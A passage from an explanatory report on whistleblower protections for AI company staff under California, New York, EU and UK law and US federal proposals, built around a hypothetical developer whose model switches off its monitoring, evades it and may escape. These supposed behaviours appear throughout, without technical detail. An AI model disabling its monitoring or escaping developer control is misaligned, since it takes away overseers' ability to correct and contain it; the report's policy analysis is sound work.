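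A developer warning the public should avoid illustrating the danger with a list of its model's impressive capabilities. A foreign government could learn from a benchmark score how far behind it was, but would learn nothing about whether the model can be controlled. Evidence that the model switches off its monitoring would illustrate the control problem and be much less attractive to someone who wants a weapon.

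Other developers may still assume they would handle the problem better. Larkfield could therefore give the tests to them, including those in China, while withholding the logs that show how its model got around the monitoring. A careless developer could then train its model to pass the tests without making it safer. But a rival that found its own model switching off its monitoring would have direct evidence of the danger.

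## Does the law protect someone who warns the public?

If Larkfield's leaders don't want to give a warning and keep the failed tests from the panel, the engineer who ran some of those tests must decide whether to speak out herself. Whether Larkfield could fire or sue her for it depends on where she works, whom she tells and whether she can point to a broken law. In California she would have a good case if she went to the attorney general but a poor one if she went to a newspaper. In parts of Europe the law might protect her either way.

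### Dangerous but legal

Legislators wrote most whistleblower laws for people who discover that their employer has broken the law. California's general statute (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024) protects staff who report a violation to a government agency, a manager or a colleague able to correct it. This works well for an accountant who finds fraud, but Larkfield's engineer has found signs that a model may escape, and no American law plainly forbids a company from training such a model.

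In June 2025, New York's legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, that banned developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The governor got the ban removed in negotiations before the law was final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The ban would have applied only to releasing a model, not to training it.

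The safety laws that did pass mostly require developers to publish and report information, which gives staff a few violations to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield described its panel in the framework, its executives probably broke the law when they withheld the tests. If it described the panel only in an internal memo, they may have done nothing illegal.

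A law can close this gap by protecting people who report a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. California, New York and Britain all do this to some extent, but they differ on how serious the danger must be and who may hear about it.

### California: officials but not journalists

SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's own rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be foreseeable and material. It must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

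- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If Larkfield's next model escaped, it would evade its developer's control, but the engineer is protected only if she also expects it to do enough damage. A model that copied itself to a rented server and sat idle would not qualify. Neither would a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody, unless she could show that something much worse might follow. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the approach of federal whistleblower law, which has protected reports of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades. Courts have not read those words to require employees to wait for a catastrophe.

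The danger provision covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer ran safety tests, so she almost certainly qualifies. A colleague who trains the model and only hears about the results probably does not, although he could still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general statute. The definition mentions neither contractors nor former employees, so the provision would give little help to the contractor who found the results or to the outside members of Larkfield's panel.

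Under SB 53, the engineer may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, the general public and independent experts. The law also does not mention outside safety organisations, and contacts with such organisations were part of OpenAI's dispute in October 2026 with the three safety researchers it had fired. When Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, they were relying more on Anthropic's tolerance than on this law.

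A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with any officer or director accused in it. The quarterly briefing could get the test results to Larkfield's board even if the head of safety wanted to suppress them. But the next model may escape within months, so the briefing could come too late.

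If Larkfield punishes her for a protected report, she only has to show that the report contributed to its decision. Larkfield must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. A court can order Larkfield to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would scare other staff out of speaking up. If she wins, the court can make Larkfield pay her legal fees. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls SB 53 a step forward because it recognises that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

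All this may protect the engineer without her warning reaching anyone outside the government. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law. The attorney general may pass them to legislators, the governor or federal officials, but must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. From January 2027 the attorney general must also give the legislature and governor an anonymised yearly summary. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Larkfield signed a secret testing contract with the NSA, the engineer might find that she had lost some of her protection.

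### New York's older law

The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. The first version protected employees and contractors who reported AI risks, but legislators removed that section before passing the bill. MultiState reports that the office of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, believed New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's law but did not restore the section. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

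Bores's office was largely right. The labour law, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. It sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers employees in any job, former employees and individual contractors. It also protects people who refuse to take part, so an engineer in New York might be able to decline work on the next training run without losing her job.

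She could take her concern to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, she would normally have to tell a supervisor and give Larkfield a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She could skip this step if the danger were imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that the supervisor already knew and would do nothing. If Larkfield retaliated, a court could give her back her job and lost pay, and add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful. But the court could also make her pay Larkfield's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

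New York's law, which doesn't mention AI, also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press. But it might protect a member of a training team better than California's law, which was written for AI companies.

### Europe's Article 15

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) does protect some people who go public. It applies to information about a breach of EU law that someone acquires through work. Under Article 15, a person may disclose the breach publicly in any of these situations:

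- She reported it to the authorities, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that it may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or achieve little, for example because an authority is colluding with her employer or someone may destroy the evidence.

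This is close to a last resort, but more generous in that fear of retaliation is enough to justify going public. Larkfield's engineer could not easily wait three months for an answer, so she would probably rely on the danger being imminent.

If she meets the test, the directive frees her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets, provided she reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If Larkfield then treats her badly, the court presumes retaliation and Larkfield must justify what it did. The ban on retaliation covers withheld promotions, poor references and industry-wide blacklists. She can't sign these rights away, even in exit terms like those OpenAI once used. However, the directive does not override laws on classified information, and it requires penalties for people who knowingly publish falsehoods.

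Her main difficulty would be finding a breach, because grave danger alone is not enough. The directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful, or that defeats the purpose of the rules, in the areas of EU law it covers. Future breaches count only if they are "very likely to occur". The AI Act's drafters wanted the directive to protect people who report infringements of the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 172*). According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, that protection became explicit on August 2, 2026. Before then, an employee's concern about AI had to fall within an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

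Koivula and Koch describe an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. They consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from using a model inside the company. Larkfield has not released the model it is testing and has not finished the next one, so its lawyers would argue that the engineer had no breach to report. She might still win, because the directive also protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information fell within its scope.

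Her protection also depends on her country, because a directive tells governments what their laws must achieve and each government writes its own. Koivula and Koch note that countries have applied the public disclosure rule differently, often with extra restrictions, and that in 2024 the European Commission found weaknesses in several national laws. The professional relationship must also fall under EU law, a requirement that excludes most people who work for AI companies in San Francisco.

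The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, launched an online reporting tool at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), before the explicit protection began. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that anyone professionally connected to a provider of such models can send a report and documents in any EU language, anonymously if they wish. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is. The directive gives reports to EU bodies the same protection as reports to national authorities, so if the AI Office ignored the engineer for three months, she could probably go public.

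### Britain's test of reasonableness

British law can protect the engineer even if she has not found a breach. A UK Government factsheet lists danger to someone's health or safety as a ground for protection, separate from crimes and breaches of legal duties. She must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a past, present or likely danger of this kind. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, the danger can be in another country, so someone at Google DeepMind in London could report a training run in the United States.

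To be protected, workers usually have to tell their employer, a legal adviser or a "prescribed person", which generally means a regulator on an official list. Sections 43G and 43H allow them to tell others, including journalists. Both require the worker to reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not to disclose it for personal gain, and to act reasonably in all the circumstances. An engineer who sold her story to a newspaper would probably lose protection.

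Section 43G also requires one of three things: the worker has already told her employer or a prescribed regulator substantially the same information; she reasonably believes her employer will punish her for doing so; or no suitable regulator exists and she reasonably believes her employer will hide or destroy the evidence. A tribunal then considers whom she told, how serious the problem is and what happened after any earlier report. Larkfield's engineer asked two managers why they were withholding the results, but a question may not count as disclosing information. She would be wise to email them the results before warning the public.

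Section 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* has no such requirement, but it applies only if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". A model escaping human control would surely qualify. However, a worker's reasonable belief that the failure was that serious is not enough, so a tribunal could accept that she was honest and still rule against her.

The team's 20% estimate is also a problem, because in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in these rules to mean at least probable. By that standard, an escape is not likely. But the engineer could reply that a 20% chance of disaster already puts people in danger, just as a drunk driver endangers pedestrians he will probably miss. Her evidence fits California's standard of "foreseeable and material risk" better.

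The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which introduced these rules, required wider disclosures to be made in good faith. Parliament removed that condition in 2013, so a worker who resents her boss can now win, although a tribunal may reduce her compensation by up to a quarter for bad faith. If Larkfield dismissed her for a protected disclosure, the dismissal would be automatically unfair and her compensation would have no upper limit. Any term in an agreement that barred a protected disclosure would be void.

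### The complaint about OpenAI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, prohibits anyone from impeding a person from telling it about a possible violation of securities law, including through a secrecy agreement. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards.

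The complaint came soon after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, but it was about employees' access to the government. The exit agreements stopped people from criticising the company in public, and the SEC's rule does not generally forbid such agreements. In response to the complaint, OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

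The SEC can enforce the rule against privately held companies. In 2023 it fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The SEC announced no penalty against OpenAI in the year after the complaint, but this does not show that it rejected the allegations, because its investigations are normally confidential.

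Larkfield's engineer could also usefully report to the SEC if Larkfield had sold shares while hiding the failed tests from investors. Deceiving investors can be illegal even when training the model is not. Koivula and Koch report that the SEC has recovered more than $6.3 billion in penalties through its whistleblower programme since 2010. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, and it has no obvious power to stop a training run because the model might escape.

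### Proposals in Congress

In May 2025, Republican senator Chuck Grassley proposed a broader remedy with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In his office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he argued that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging staff from talking to the government.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Keeping the failed tests from the panel would probably count as such a failure.

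The bill would protect her if she told her managers, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, but not if she told a journalist. If Larkfield fired her, she would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days. If she won, Larkfield would have to reinstate her, pay twice her lost wages with interest and compensate her for other losses. The bill would also prevent employers from making staff give up these rights or go to private arbitration first.

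Supporters kept pressing for the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. In July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill as in committee and recorded no action there.

The Great American AI Act, a much wider proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also includes whistleblower protection. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that they released it on June 4, 2026 as a draft for comment, not a formal bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would protect employees of frontier developers but also restrict state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so California staff would need to check whether the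 federal protections would add to their existing rights or replace them. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft in July, as a bill about audits and transparency reports.

Sayidali and colleagues favour a provision in the defence bill that would protect contractors as well as employees. Congress passes this bill every year, so it was probably the quickest way to get protection into law. In early December 2026, the current Congress had about a month left. Any of these proposals that it does not pass in that time will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

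### One engineer in three places

The table shows how the laws of California, the EU and Britain would each apply to Larkfield's engineer if she worked there, honestly believed what she reported and had good evidence for it.

| | She tells a regulator | She tells a journalist | She publishes the test documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 protects her if she goes to the attorney general or a federal authority and reasonably fears a danger above the catastrophic threshold | SB 53 does not protect her | SB 53 does not protect her, and Larkfield could sue her for revealing trade secrets |
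| EU | The directive protects her if she reasonably believes that Larkfield has breached the AI Act or another law it covers | It protects her if there is also an imminent danger, or if she meets another condition in Article 15 | The same test applies; she must also reasonably think the documents necessary to reveal the breach, and may still face charges if she committed a separate crime to get them |
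| Britain | The law protects her if the regulator is on the official list for such dangers and she reasonably believes the information is substantially true | Section 43G or 43H may protect her if telling the journalist was reasonable | The same sections apply, but publishing everything to everyone is harder to justify, and she loses protection if publication is itself a crime |

In all three places she is safest reporting to a regulator, but the regulator may be unable or unwilling to stop the training run. If she has to tell the public, she should generally disclose only what is needed to make the danger clear. For example, a journalist could report that the model switches off its monitoring without printing the logs that show how. Limiting the disclosure in this way would strengthen her case in Europe and Britain.

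An employee who warns the public also can't easily predict how the law will treat her. A tribunal would decide whether the danger was imminent and whether her disclosure was reasonable, perhaps a year after she lost her job. By then the model might have run safely for months, which could make her fear look unreasonable.

### Secrets, shares and careers

Outside Europe and Britain, trade secret law is probably the greatest legal risk for someone who warns the public. A 2016 U.S. federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover talking to a reporter or reporting a model that is dangerous but legal.

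The laws also do little to protect a whistleblower's shares. A court might compensate someone for shares she lost because her employer unlawfully fired her. But an engineer who resigns to speak freely will normally forfeit any shares she has not yet earned, and no law treats that as retaliation. If her warning lowers the value of the shares she keeps, nobody has to compensate her for the loss.

Several of these laws are meant to protect a whistleblower's future career. The EU directive and the Senate bill forbid blacklisting, and New York forbids employers to damage a former employee's job prospects. But only a few companies train frontier models. If each quietly decides that hiring the engineer isn't worth the trouble, she will find it almost impossible to prove that they agreed to exclude her, and no court can order a rival to hire her.

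The laws in this section protect individuals, so they would give Larkfield little help if it decided to warn the public. Investors might sue over the fall in its share price, and a rival might sue if Larkfield wrongly claimed that the rival's model was about to escape. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to alarms as well as reassurances, but it exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. An honest and reasonable false alarm should therefore not bring a state penalty, though the exemption would not stop an investor's lawsuit.

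California's law could still give some force to a promise to warn the public. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Larkfield put its promise in the framework and then stayed silent after the trigger was met, it would probably be breaking the law. Its engineer could report that violation without proving that a catastrophe was near, and so could colleagues outside the safety team. But a $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions at stake, and Larkfield could avoid it by removing the promise beforehand. SB 53 would then require it only to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.
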